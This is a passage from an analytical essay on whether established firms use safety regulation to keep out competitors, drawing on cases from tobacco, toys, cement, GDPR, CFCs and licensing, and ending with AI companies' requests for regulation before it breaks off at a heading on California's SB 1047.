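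The FDA's e-cigarette decisions did not always favour the big cigarette companies. In April 2022 it refused several myBlu products from the multinational Imperial Brands and approved several from NJOY, then a small independent company, according to Altria and Juul Labs' *Respondents' Motion for Official Notice of Recent FDA Decisions*. The FTC's *Complaint Counsel's Second Motion Requesting Official Notice of FDA Decision*, filed by the opposing side in the same antitrust case, records that in May the FDA approved some Vuse products from Reynolds, which had fought the law. Altria bought NJOY the following year. An approval that is expensive and slow to get is valuable to whoever holds it, and a company with Altria's money can buy one that another firm has obtained.

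*The Regulatory Capture of FDA Tobacco Policy* (Weiss, 2024) argues that a coalition of tobacco-control groups, rather than the industry, has captured the agency's tobacco policy. In Yandle's terms, the Baptists would control the policy.

### Mattel and the toy-testing law of 2008

In 2007 Mattel recalled millions of toys made in China, some because their paint contained lead and others because small magnets could come loose and be swallowed. Its chief executive, Robert Eckert, apologised before a Senate subcommittee that September and described the extra paint checks the company had introduced. The same month, the toy industry's trade association, to which Mattel belonged, asked the federal government to require safety testing for all toys.

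A company in Mattel's position had an obvious reason to ask for a federal testing rule, because parents could not tell safe toys from unsafe ones and the rule might bring them back to the shops. Eckert's testimony and the association's request fit that explanation, but they also fit a plan to burden small competitors. Researchers have no open archive of Mattel's internal papers, like the one for Philip Morris, that would let them check the company's motive.

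The Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act, which became law in August 2008, set strict limits on lead in products for children aged twelve and under and required an accredited outside laboratory to test those products. A manufacturer could apply to use its own laboratory instead. The Consumer Product Safety Commission could accept the laboratory if it protected consumers at least as well as an outside one and had safeguards against pressure from the rest of the company. Mattel applied, and in 2009 the commission accepted several of its laboratories, a few months after the company agreed to pay a $2.3 million penalty over the lead paint.

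This exception is the clearest benefit Mattel is known to have sought for itself. Seeking it was different from asking for compulsory testing, and the exception had a defensible purpose, since a large company's own testers may know its products better than outside testers do. Still, only a company with a great many products to test would find it worthwhile to run a laboratory that met the conditions. Critics also found it odd that Mattel could now certify its own toys when its recalls had done so much to bring about the law.

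The cost of testing alarmed small toymakers, and some formed the Handmade Toy Alliance to fight for changes. Testing a design costs the same however many toys are sold, so a $1,000 test would add $5 to the cost of each toy for a craftsman who sells 200, and half a cent for a company that sells 200,000. Many small makers had never used the paints or plastics that caused the recalls, but they would still have had to pay for tests.

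The commission put off most of the testing requirements early in 2009 and later extended the delay. In August 2011 Congress changed the law to let businesses with no more than $1 million in annual sales register as small-batch manufacturers. They could then avoid outside testing for many of the requirements on any product of which they made no more than 7,500 units a year. They still had to meet the safety limits, and they still needed outside tests for the most serious hazards, such as lead in paint and small parts that could choke a child. Firms just above the sales or production limits got no exemption. Much of the delayed testing became compulsory only at the end of 2011, after Congress had acted, so many of the smallest firms never bore the full cost they had feared.

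Mattel's reaction to this exemption would be better evidence of its aims than its earlier support for testing. The House passed the change by 421 votes to 2, so any large toymaker that fought it persuaded almost nobody there. Sales figures from these years can't settle the matter either, because the law came during a recession and large parts of it were on hold for three years.

### How good is the evidence of intent?

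Wilson's testimony for the meatpackers comes closest to documentary proof of an anti-competitive aim. He publicly told Congress that smaller firms had a cost advantage and that he wanted the law to remove it. He could reply that they had this advantage only because they escaped a rule he had to obey, and that equal treatment is not exclusion. But he still wanted the rule because it would raise his rivals' costs, and no one has shown that Philip Morris or Mattel had that motive. Newman thinks the law was a gift to the big packers, but concludes that Kolko was wrong to claim they actively lobbied for a government-enforced cartel.

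There are far more documents on Philip Morris, and they prove that it wanted a better reputation and a law it could accept, and that it was ready to block a bill that exposed it to more lawsuits. Its rivals' fears and the 2007 cut-off date show how the law could have helped it against them, but not that this was its motive. The evidence on Mattel shows that it gained permission to use its own laboratories, but not that it backed the rules for that reason.

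## Do stricter rules measurably protect established firms?

A rule can protect established firms even if none of them asked for it, so economists have looked for signs of protection in share prices, market shares, and the number of new plants and products. Their strongest evidence comes from the American cement industry, where a 1990 law seems to have kept new plants out and made existing ones more valuable. The results for cotton mills and mobile apps are much less clear.

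### Cotton dust and share prices

In 1978 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) tightened its limit on cotton dust, which can cause a serious lung disease in textile workers who breathe it for years. The textile industry's trade association challenged the new standard in court, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1981. Maloney and McCormick (1982), in *A Positive Theory of Environmental Quality Regulation*, concluded from share prices that the regulated companies had gained. Hughes, Magat and Ricks (1986), in *The Economic Consequences of the OSHA Cotton Dust Standards*, found no such gain.

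A share-price study, also called an event study, assumes that a company's share price reflects the profits investors expect it to earn. If news of a rule makes them expect higher profits, the price should rise when they learn of it. But most shares also move with the market as a whole, so researchers first use an ordinary period to estimate how a company's shares normally respond to the market. The part of the return that this doesn't explain is the abnormal return:

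abnormal return = R − (a + b × M)

Here R is the return on the share, M is the return on the market, and a and b are the estimates from the ordinary period. Suppose a is zero and b is 1.2. If the market rises by 1% on the day of the news and the share rises by 3%, the abnormal return is 1.8%. For a company worth $500 million, that is a gain of about $9 million. Researchers then average the abnormal returns of all the affected companies and test whether the average is larger than chance would produce.

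The method suits this question because a share price should reflect all of a rule's effects on a company's profit, including those that come through its competitors. If a company has to spend $10 million on compliance and its shares still rise on news of the rule, investors presumably expect it to gain more than $10 million from the rule in other ways.

Hughes and colleagues examined the major events in the development of the cotton dust standard. No single event changed textile share prices by a statistically significant amount. Together, the price changes suggested that investors expected the standard either to hurt the industry or to have no effect on it. The larger cotton companies did not gain an advantage either, which contradicts Maloney and McCormick.

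Two such studies can disagree because researchers have to decide on which dates investors learned something new. OSHA spent years developing this standard, so investors may have foreseen each step, and share prices would then have moved before it became official. The effects are also small. If a rule would reduce a company's value by 2%, and a hearing raises the chance of its adoption from 50% to 60%, the share price should fall by only 0.2%. Share prices often move by more than that for no identifiable reason. Combining the events, as Hughes and colleagues did, makes the result less dependent on any one date, so their finding deserves more weight than a single day's reaction. But it is not precise enough to rule out a small gain for a few companies.

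Event studies are also limited to companies with traded shares, which excludes the small private mills that a strict rule would be most likely to ruin. The method can therefore detect a gain to large companies, but it can't show that the gain came from their small rivals' losses.

Share prices also reflect investors' expectations, which may be wrong. *Cotton dust regulation* (Viscusi, 1985) found that the standard had improved workers' health as intended and had cost much less than first predicted. Investors who believed the early predictions would have marked textile shares down too far.

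Viscusi still put the rule's cost far above estimates of what its results were worth, and he thought much more efficient methods could have achieved similar results. In Yandle's theory, a needlessly expensive method suggests that somebody profits from the expense. Large cotton companies were the obvious candidates, but Hughes and colleagues found no evidence that they profited.

### Large firms and small firms

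Bartel and Thomas (1987), in *Predation through Regulation*, studied how OSHA and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) affected wages and profits across industries. They distinguished the direct cost of obeying a rule from the indirect gain that a firm receives when the rule hurts its competitors more. A firm can gain in this way because its competitors must spend more to comply, or because inspectors enforce the rule more strictly against them. They concluded that the rules favoured large firms over small ones, and firms in the older industrial North over those in the South and West.

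This would explain why an event study of one industry could miss the effect, since some firms' gains and others' losses may cancel out in the average. But size and region were correlated with many other differences between American firms, such as unionisation and energy costs, whose effects are hard to separate from those of regulation. Data on wages and profits can show who gained, but they can't prove the intent implied by the word "predation" in the title.

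### Cement plants after 1990

Cement offers a better test because the product is standardised and the markets are local. It sold for about $65 to $75 a ton in the 1990s, and American producers reported that shipping a ton cost under $6 for journeys of up to 50 miles but almost $26 for 500 miles or more. Builders therefore depend on the few plants in their region, and one new plant can noticeably lower the price.

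Ryan (2012), in *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry*, studied the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act. The amendments required existing cement plants to obtain operating permits, at a cost the industry estimated at $5 million to $10 million. New plants also needed an extra environmental certification, which industry sources expected to add $5 million to $10 million to the cost of building. The amendments covered new classes of pollutants too, but the EPA took twelve years to issue the final requirements for these, so the cost of producing a ton of cement hardly changed and Ryan could concentrate on the cost of entry.

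Companies don't publish the full cost of entering a market, so Ryan inferred it from their behaviour. He used data on American plants from 1980 to 1999 to estimate how firms in different situations had invested, entered and left. He then used a model of competition to calculate what a new plant could expect to earn in each situation. In the model, each potential entrant has its own entry cost and enters only if it expects to earn more than that. For example, if a new plant would be worth $50 million and firms take up one such opportunity in ten, about one potential entrant in ten must have an entry cost below $50 million. Ryan estimated that the share with entry costs below $50 million was 9.6% before the amendments and 3.8% after them. He estimated that the average entry cost rose by 22%, from about $183 million to about $223 million.

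He simulated a market based on demand in Alabama, with two established firms and two potential entrants, first under the old entry costs and then under the new ones. Under the new costs, the market had four firms 40% less often. The price was about $1.44 a ton (roughly 2%) higher, and buyers lost about $63 million over the life of the market. The larger established firm gained about $33 million, a 6% increase in its profit. It also had to pay for its operating permit, but if that cost no more than $10 million, the firm was still at least $23 million better off than without the amendments.

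Firms gained only if they were already in the market. Ryan also simulated a new market with four potential entrants and no established firms, where the higher entry costs reduced producers' total profit by about $11 million. The weaker competition that entrants could expect did not make up for what they had paid to enter. This fits the earlier point that an incumbent's advantage comes from having already spent money it cannot recover.

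The study's main weakness is that it compares the periods before and after the amendments. They applied to every American cement maker, so Ryan had no unaffected group for comparison. Entry was also rare, with fifteen new plants in the years before the amendments and four afterwards, so a few decisions made for other reasons could have changed the estimate considerably.

The estimated rise of about $40 million in the cost of entry is also at least four times what industry sources expected certification to cost. Delay and the risk of refusal may explain some of the difference, since they discourage builders but aren't included in an engineer's estimate. But Ryan's method counts anything that kept new plants away after 1990 as a cost of entry, whether or not the amendments caused it. Continued demand for cement supports his estimate. By his figures, American plants ran at 96% of capacity in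 1998, up from 83% in 1990, and firms imported more cement instead of building new plants. However, the option of importing may itself have been a reason not to build.

Ryan's figures for gains and losses are imprecise. The larger firm's gain of $33 million has a standard error (a measure of an estimate's uncertainty) of $19 million, so by the usual convention it can't be distinguished from zero. He multiplied a $30 million loss in one typical market by the 27 regional markets to get a national loss of at least $810 million, with a standard error of $486 million. His upper figure of $3.2 billion assumes the whole industry had to start again from nothing, and he gives it little weight.

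Despite these reservations, Ryan's study is still the best evidence that a costly rule can raise an incumbent's profit. An ordinary cost estimate would have counted the permit only as a loss to established firms, ignoring the competitors the permit kept out.

### Apps and web suppliers under Europe's privacy law

More recent evidence comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in the European Union in May 2018. The GDPR is a privacy law, so its effects may differ from those of a safety rule. Companies have to spend money on legal advice and data protection, but they also need users' consent to process personal data, which can reduce their revenue from targeted advertising. A safety rule would usually add compliance costs without reducing advertising revenue.

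*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. The number of apps on offer fell by about a third around the time GDPR took effect. About 100,000 apps had been leaving the store each quarter, but 600,000 left in the second quarter of 2018. The number of new apps then fell by 47%.

To measure the fall in new apps, the researchers compared apps from different quarters at the same age. A simple count would always have missed many of the newest apps, because the researchers found apps through the store's suggestions of similar ones, often months after launch.

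The apps that left had accounted for only about 3% of use, so their departure probably mattered little to consumers. The new apps that were never launched may have mattered more. Total use of each quarter's new apps fell by 45% relative to the size of the market, almost as much as their number. This suggests that the missing apps would have been about as popular as the ones that appeared. On that assumption, Janßen and colleagues estimate that in the long run consumers would lose about 32% of the benefit they get from apps. But the number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by only 40%. If developers had some idea of which apps would succeed, they would have dropped the weaker ones first, and the loss to consumers would be smaller.

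Like Ryan, Janßen and colleagues lacked an unaffected group for comparison, because GDPR covers the personal data of EU residents wherever the developer is based. When they compared developers by country, they found that 42% of apps from EU developers left the store in the year after the law took effect, while the figure for six countries outside the EU ranged from about 38% to 50%. They take this to mean that the law had effects worldwide, but the figures would look much the same if the apps had left for a reason unrelated to Europe.

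A response from the University of Oxford (2022) suggests that Google's own rules may help explain why the number of apps in its store fell around the time GDPR took effect. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to meet newer technical standards, and in 2018 it carried out its first large removal of outdated apps. The total fell by 116,654 in a single day, more than a month before GDPR took effect. Apple had been removing old apps all along, and its store saw no comparable drop. Apple's store shrank by 8% before the law took effect and by about a tenth in the quarters after.

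Google's clean-up can also explain some of Janßen and colleagues' evidence for the effect of GDPR. They found that the apps that left had received fewer updates, and inferred that their developers did not want to pay for compliance. But Google was removing outdated apps. They also found that apps asking for sensitive permissions, such as access to a user's location or contacts, were almost twice as likely to leave within a quarter. Google had announced that it would remove apps that collected sensitive data without a privacy policy, which would have had a similar effect.

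Their survey of 650 German developers is more convincing. One in seven reported removing an app because of the new requirements and costs, so the law clearly drove out some apps, though the survey doesn't show that it drove out a third.

Google's own changes are less likely to explain the drop in new apps. The Oxford response points to stricter app review and changes in the Play Store's search rankings, but neither would affect Apple's store, where Janßen and colleagues found that the number of new apps also fell by about half. GDPR could plausibly have caused both drops, and one in eleven of the German developers said they had decided not to launch an app they had developed. Still, both stores were about ten years old and offered millions of apps, so developers may have been losing interest anyway.

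Even if the law halved the number of newcomers, established apps may not have profited. Janßen and colleagues estimate that total app use, and with it revenue, would fall by about 31% in the long run. An app that stayed in the store would face fewer new competitors, but it might earn less from each user.

In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) come closer to measuring an advantage for large firms. They studied the outside suppliers that websites use for tasks such as showing ads and measuring traffic. Across more than 27,000 leading websites, use of these suppliers fell by 15% for EU residents in the week after the law took effect. Websites were more likely to keep the largest suppliers, and market concentration rose by 17%. In a 2020 version of the paper, Johnson and colleagues linked the increase to suppliers owned by Google and Facebook.

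A firm's market share can rise even as it loses business. Suppose websites have 100 contracts with suppliers, 50 of them with Google. If Google loses 3 contracts and its rivals together lose 12, Google's share rises from 50% to about 55% (47 of the remaining 85). Google gains only if it can later charge more or win customers that its weakened rivals would have had.

Large suppliers might also have done better for reasons unrelated to compliance costs. In their presentation of the study, Johnson and colleagues mention that large firms have more resources for compliance, but also that websites may prefer large suppliers because their products are better, and so keep them when cutting back on suppliers. If product quality is the reason, policies that help small suppliers comply would do little for those with worse products.

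According to the 2022 version of the paper by Johnson and colleagues, the overall changes had faded by the end of 2018, except among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely. Websites may have cut suppliers at first because they feared fines, then taken them back once the fear passed. If so, how long a rule protects large firms depends partly on how seriously companies expect the authorities to enforce it.

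### From an advantage to support for a rule

To show that incumbents use rules against their rivals, a critic also has to link the gains incumbents expect to their political positions. The political scientist Amanda Kennard looked for this link in *The Enemy of My Enemy* (2020), a study of which firms lobbied for US climate legislation. She argued that a firm may support a costly rule if it expects the rule to cost its competitors more, so two firms in the same industry can take opposite sides, like the two incumbents with different compliance costs in the earlier example.

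Kennard's account makes self-interest a plausible reason for a company to support a costly rule, but it can't rule out sincere belief. A power company whose managers worried about climate change might have built cleaner plants years before any law required them. A climate law would then fit the managers' beliefs and also cost the company less than its rivals, and a researcher who looked only at costs would attribute the company's support to the cost advantage.

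The cement industry shows why it can be misleading to infer from firms' gains under a law that they supported all of it. Ryan reports no campaign by cement makers for the certification of new plants. He says that, as far as he knew, no firm had by 2009 changed its production process because of the amendments, partly because the industry's trade association had opposed them in court. The established firms seem to have profited from one part of the law while resisting another that would have raised their running costs.

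Ryan's figures don't show whether the public lost overall, because they leave out the value of cleaner air, which was the purpose of the law. He points out that producing less cement also causes less pollution, and that this benefit could outweigh the harm to buyers. But if plants were still making cement the same way in 2009, the amendments had not yet done much to cut pollution per ton. Janßen and colleagues likewise leave out any value of privacy that users don't notice. They found that the share of new apps asking for at least one sensitive permission fell from about 50% to 44% after GDPR, although part of the fall continued an earlier trend.

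## When do established firms want rules tightened, and when frozen?

When someone proposes to change a safety rule, the companies already subject to it can support a stricter rule for everyone, ask to keep the present one, or support a stricter rule that applies only to newcomers. Extending the earlier example of two incumbents and one possible newcomer shows when each position is profitable.

### The same market with a rule already in place

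Suppose every firm must already spend 110 on compliance, and entering the market still costs 400. The newcomer would have to spend 510 to earn 506.25, so it stays out, and each incumbent earns 900 − 110 = 790. Both incumbents should want the rule frozen, because raising the compliance cost to 150 would reduce each one's profit by 40, and the existing rule already keeps the newcomer out.

Suppose the cost of entry falls to 250, perhaps because equipment has become cheaper. The newcomer can then enter and comply for 360, so the old rule no longer keeps it out, and each incumbent earns 506.25 − 110 = 396.25. Raising the compliance cost to 260 would bring the newcomer's total back to 510 and keep it out, leaving each incumbent with 900 − 260 = 640. The incumbents should now want the rule tightened, even though they would pay the higher cost too. They would do better still if the increase applied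 only to newcomers, because each would still earn 900 − 110 = 790.

| Cost of entry | Compliance cost | Does the newcomer enter? | Profit of each incumbent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 110 | No | 790 |
| 400 | 150 | No | 750 |
| 250 | 110 | Yes | 396.25 |
| 250 | 200 | Yes | 306.25 |
| 250 | 260 | No | 640 |
| 250 | 260 for newcomers, 110 for incumbents | No | 790 |

A moderate increase is the worst outcome for the incumbents. If compliance costs 200, the newcomer still enters, and each incumbent earns only 306.25. Incumbents who ask for 260 may get 200 as a compromise, so on these figures they should ask only if they think their chance of getting the full increase is above 27%.

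Incumbents also have to act before the newcomer enters, because a firm that has already paid to enter will comply with a tighter rule rather than leave. Tightening the rule at that point would cost each incumbent 150 without reducing competition, so they should go back to wanting a freeze.

### Companies that asked for limits on their own products

When a patent expires, the cost of entry falls suddenly because other firms can copy the product without having paid for the research. If the example is right, the original maker should then become more supportive of strict rules for that product, especially if it has a newer one to sell.

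In 2002 the chemical company Syngenta sued the EPA for failing to ban a pesticide that Syngenta had once patented and been the only company to sell. Perlman (2019), in *For Safety or Profit?*, presents the lawsuit as part of a pattern. She followed American rules on agricultural chemicals over two decades and collected companies' petitions to change them. She found that the rules routinely became stricter for older, less lucrative products, and that companies lobbied for stricter standards on their own products that earned little.

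Suppose a company earns $2 million a year from an old pesticide that generic manufacturers also sell, and $5 million from its patented replacement. If a ban on the old pesticide raised the replacement's earnings to $12 million, the company would earn $5 million a year more in total. It could not get this gain by withdrawing the old pesticide, because the generic manufacturers would keep selling it.

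The company may also know the most about the product's risks. Perlman argues that firms get the standards they want partly by choosing which scientific information to give regulators. She told Lab Manager, in *Pesticide Companies Leverage Regulations for Financial Gains*, that companies might call this corporate responsibility, but her work suggests it "is largely about increasing profits".

In the petitions, companies asked for rules that benefited them. But older pesticides may also be more dangerous than newer ones, in which case a responsible company would petition against the same products. The timing of a petition can help separate concern for safety from the pursuit of profit. A company worried about safety should ask for limits when it learns of a danger, even if its patent has ten years left. If it asks just as the patent expires, and has learned nothing new about the risk, profit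 is the more likely reason.

### DuPont's change of mind on CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were once common in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, and electronics makers used them for cleaning. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont, the world's largest producer, resisted restrictions for more than a decade. In September 1986 it backed international limits on CFC production, and in March 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs.

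DuPont said it based the 1988 decision on science. A panel organised by NASA had just reported that the ozone layer was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. A DuPont scientist had served on the panel, and senior managers took less than a week to accept his advice to end production. One company official told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week.

This may be true, but Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, argue that DuPont already understood the financial effects in 1986. CFCs had not been very profitable since the late 1970s, when American restrictions on their use in spray cans left producers with too much capacity. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few companies had the research capability to develop them. Customers would not pay such prices while they could still buy CFCs, so the market for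 substitutes depended on government action. DuPont could also afford to give up CFCs, which brought in only 2% of its revenue in 1987.

Some observers have suspected that DuPont acted because its patents were running out, as in the pesticide cases. DuPont denied this, and *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995* (Smith, 1998) supports the denial, recording that the CFC patents expired in the 1940s.

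Researchers also disagree about how close DuPont was to having substitutes. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, its scientists had identified several by the late 1970s, but all were too toxic or too expensive. Dugoua (2025), in *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, found that the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty limiting CFCs, increased research on alternatives. In an earlier version, Dugoua (2021) compared CFC substitutes with molecules with similar uses but no connection to ozone. After countries signed the treaty, patents on the substitutes rose by 400% and scientific articles by 500% relative to the comparison group. According to a summary of this research, the treaty prompted almost all of the innovation.

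These accounts can be reconciled, because a company can know which molecules are promising without knowing how to make them safely and cheaply. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, reports that DuPont spent about $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s, revived the programme in 1986 and spent over $45 million in 1989 alone. A company may support a standard that it cannot yet meet. When DuPont first supported limits, it had no finished product to sell, but it had good reason to think it would develop one before most of its rivals.

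CFCs had been a poor business for years, so profit alone does not explain why DuPont waited until 1986. British scientists discovered the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985, and DuPont's own scientists concluded the next year that growing production would seriously damage the ozone layer. People in the industry also expected strict American rules if they did nothing.

The scientific findings and the political pressure they created best explain when DuPont changed its position, but they do not fully explain the change. Falkner points out that the NASA report did not require any particular policy, and DuPont could have kept defending the 1987 treaty as a reasonable compromise, as most industries that used CFCs did. The prospect of selling substitutes helps explain why DuPont changed its position before others did.

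### Resisting the next step

The 1987 treaty did not cover hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), close relatives of CFCs that do less damage to the ozone layer, so manufacturers could comply by switching to them. Falkner reports that DuPont, Elf Atochem of France and Montedison of Italy expanded their production of HCFCs, although scientists had warned as early as 1988 that the most common one might prove unacceptable. DuPont resisted when environmental groups called for a ban on many HCFCs.

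In 1990 a DuPont spokesman told Congress to be sceptical of claims that other technologies could soon replace HCFCs in every use. The company also argued that even the possibility of regulation would discourage investment in substitutes and keep customers on CFCs longer. Congress nevertheless voted for an eventual ban on the most common HCFC. The producers did better internationally, where a 1990 agreement set only a voluntary end date of 2040, or 2020 if possible. In 1992 American negotiators, with French support, won permission to use HCFCs in air conditioning for large buildings until 2030.

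The British company ICI, by contrast, added no new capacity for HCFCs and moved faster into hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine and were thought harmless to ozone. It told its customers and the British government that an early switch to HFCs was feasible. Most European governments later campaigned for an early end to some of the transitional chemicals, while the United States, which had led the campaign against CFCs, resisted.

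This comparison is the strongest evidence in the ozone case that a company's investments affect how strict a rule it wants, because DuPont and ICI had access to the same science. But ICI may have chosen HFCs because its managers already believed that HCFCs were harmful or that governments would soon ban them. In that case, the same belief would have led ICI both to invest in HFCs and to support stricter rules.

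The companies' resistance was not necessarily bad for the public. If they were right that customers would otherwise have kept using CFCs, an early ban on HCFCs could have done more harm than good. In 1995 an expert panel that included industry specialists found that ending HCFC use by 2015 was technically possible but too expensive to justify, because existing cooling equipment would last well past that date.

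Still, industry had been wrong before about what was feasible. Electronics makers had called one CFC solvent essential, but after some of them found other cleaning methods, world consumption of the solvent fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992.

Refrigerators are a case closer to the example, because an existing rule already kept a newcomer out. In 1992 the environmental group Greenpeace persuaded a nearly bankrupt East German manufacturer to make refrigerators cooled by hydrocarbons, which do not harm the ozone layer. Four years later these refrigerators had 90% of the German household market. American health and safety regulations effectively kept them out of the United States. Manufacturers there had chosen HFCs and, Falkner argues, had no incentive to change. Falkner does not show that the manufacturers had sought those regulations, but they had an obvious interest in keeping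 them.

In 2015 DuPont spun off its coolant business into Chemours, which invested hundreds of millions of dollars in a new generation of refrigerants. According to The Intercept (2018), Chemours's chief executive met the head of the EPA in May 2017, and the company wanted the agency's help to promote these refrigerants and hold off more environmentally friendly ones.

### Stricter rules for newcomers only

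Incumbents in the example most prefer a rule that binds only newcomers. Stavins (2005), in *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, found such rules throughout American law, including laws on air pollution, water, waste, cars, workplaces and buildings. He attributes their popularity partly to the profits they protect. Strict standards can raise prices and profits by limiting output, but the higher profits last only if newcomers stay out. Environmental groups also often support strict standards for new plants as a sign of progress, and legislators can vote for them without threatening jobs at existing plants.

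Stavins also gives reasons unrelated to keeping out rivals for regulating new plants more strictly than old ones. Installing pollution controls in a new plant often costs less than adding them to an old one, and many people think it unfair to change the rules for plants already built. The prevalence of these stricter rules for new plants is therefore weak evidence that incumbents obtained them by lobbying.

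There is better evidence that exempting existing plants from stricter rules protects incumbents. Stavins cites a study by Becker and Henderson of several industries from 1963 to 1992, which found that stricter rules for new sources of pollution significantly reduced the number of new plants. In part of the chemical industry, exemptions kept old plants running that would otherwise have been unprofitable.

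Such rules can work against their purpose for a time. When the United States tightened emission standards for new cars in 1981, sales fell and people kept their older, dirtier cars longer. Stavins reports one estimate that carbon monoxide emissions were about 1% higher over the first four years than they would have been without the new standards, but 4.5% lower by 1990.

An exemption may also discourage a company from improving its plants or products. An American power plant could lose its exemption if its owner made a major modification that increased emissions. *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* found some evidence that the risk of enforcement reduced capital spending at coal-fired plants. An exemption tied to an old plant or product is therefore worth most to a company that does not plan to expand or change it.

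Occupational licensing provides a direct measure of how much new rules benefit people who are exempt from them. When an American state begins to license an occupation, it often exempts people already working in it from the new requirements. Han and Kleiner (2021), in *Analyzing the Influence of Occupational Licensing Duration and Grandfathering on Wage Determination*, studied fifteen occupations over 75 years and found that licensing raised the wages of these exempt workers by almost 5%.

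Census data do not identify exempt workers, so in a 2018 draft of the study, Han and Kleiner inferred who they were from their experience. If a therapist had worked for ten years in a state that introduced licensing five years ago, they assumed she had started before the law and was exempt. This method misclassifies some people who changed careers. Part of the wage gain may also come from customers trusting a licensed occupation more, rather than from the shortage of new practitioners.

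In the draft, newcomers still earned about 8% more than exempt workers. But newcomers had to have more education, and such differences would predict a gap of about 11%. Exempt workers were therefore paid slightly more, relative to newcomers, than their qualifications would suggest.

The draft also describes established practitioners asking for stricter entry requirements. New physical therapists needed a bachelor's degree in the 1990s and a doctorate by 2016 to 2018. The profession's national association promoted the change, which let existing therapists keep practising without a doctorate. The association may have believed that patients needed better-trained therapists, but the exemption is hard to reconcile with that belief unless existing therapists' experience made up for the missing education.

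### Reasons for tightening that involve no barrier

A company may want a stricter rule because it sells what others will need to comply. DuPont's chairman later wrote that CFC substitutes could never have competed without regulation, because they cost more. A rule that creates demand for a better technology can reward a company for developing it. Maxwell and Briscoe advise governments and environmental groups to seek such companies as allies.

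The strategy is also risky for the company. After the CFC treaty, makers of spray cans switched to cheaper hydrocarbons and electronics firms stopped using CFC-type solvents, so DuPont never got much of the market it had hoped for. Congress also taxed the extra profits producers could make on CFCs as the supply shrank.

A company that faces strict rules at home may want the same rules for its competitors abroad. In the 1970s, American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world CFC market because of restrictions on spray cans, while European producers continued to sell CFCs for that use. By the mid-1980s, a court settlement required the EPA to decide on further limits. NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior* recounts that the Reagan administration knew American companies might be the only ones barred from using CFCs if there was no treaty. A company in that position may support tighter rules just to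 remove a disadvantage it already has.

Finally, a company may fear that a careless rival will cause an accident, which could make buyers distrust the whole industry or lead the government to shut it down. Suppose the newcomer in the example has already entered, so that tightening the rule from 110 to 150 excludes nobody and costs each incumbent 40. If an accident would destroy the market, each incumbent would lose the 506.25 it earns there. The stricter rule would be worth its cost if it reduced the chance of such an accident by more than about 8 percentage points.

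A company that fears a rival's accident benefits when the rival finds a cheaper way to be safe, so it should welcome public funding for safety tests and be willing to share its own methods. A company that wants to keep rivals out should oppose both. This difference is a weaker test of motive when the company sells the safety technology. In 1990 governments rejected compulsory licensing of CFC substitutes, which suited DuPont, but a company that has spent millions on research has reason to want payment for it whether or not it wants to exclude rivals.

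### Conditions that predict each preference

- An incumbent is likely to want a rule tightened for everyone if entry has become cheaper but newcomers have not yet arrived, or if it expects to meet the stricter standard more easily than its rivals. It is also likely to do so if it has little to lose from giving up the old product, or much to lose from a rival's accident.
- It is likely to want a freeze if the present rule already keeps newcomers out, or if they have entered and a stricter rule would not drive them out. Recent investment in meeting the present standard makes a freeze more attractive, as does a next step that favours someone else's technology.
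- It is likely to want stricter rules for newcomers only if the law can easily separate old from new, as it can with plants and licences, and if the incumbent can keep using what is exempt without having to expand or replace it.

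## What have frontier AI companies actually asked governments to do?

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the best-known request for AI regulation in May 2023, when he told a US Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license AI models above a certain level of capability. The agency could revoke the licence of a company that broke the safety standards. Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, added that regulation should encourage safety while letting people enjoy the technology's benefits. IBM's witness at the same hearing opposed a new agency and preferred rules for particular uses of AI.

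Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the subcommittee in July that new AI models should have to pass safety tests, including tests by outsiders, before the public could use them. He compared the models of the near future to cars and aeroplanes.

Neither man was commenting on a bill that was about to pass. Lawmakers wrote bills over the next three years, and the companies were often less favourable towards those.

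### Licences in Washington, a narrower law in Brussels

Six days after Altman's hearing, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed an international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would inspect the most powerful AI projects, require audits and restrict how companies released their systems. Companies and open-source projects below "a significant capability threshold" would be exempt from licences and audits, which OpenAI called burdensome. OpenAI also suggested that developers might agree to limit how fast AI capability grew each year, an idea that returned in 2026, when it was called pacing.

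OpenAI had meanwhile been trying to narrow the European Union's draft AI Act, which put its heaviest duties on high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. Some lawmakers wanted to treat general-purpose models as high-risk too, whatever people used them for. In September 2022 OpenAI sent EU officials a white paper, later published by *Time*, arguing that its model GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, although some uses of it might be. Google and Microsoft had lobbied along similar lines. The European Parliament's version of June 2023 left general-purpose models out of the high-risk class and gave their makers separate, lighter duties.

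OpenAI's two positions can be reconciled, since it wanted licences for future models and thought GPT-3 was well below the danger level. But the licence was still only an idea, with no stated threshold, while the EU's draft would have covered a product OpenAI was already selling.

The final Act led to a code of practice, published in July 2025, under which the makers of the most capable models assess severe risks and write down how they will control them. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, saying that the code went beyond the Act and created legal uncertainty. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the chapter on safety and security and criticised the rest as harmful to innovation.

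### California's SB 1047

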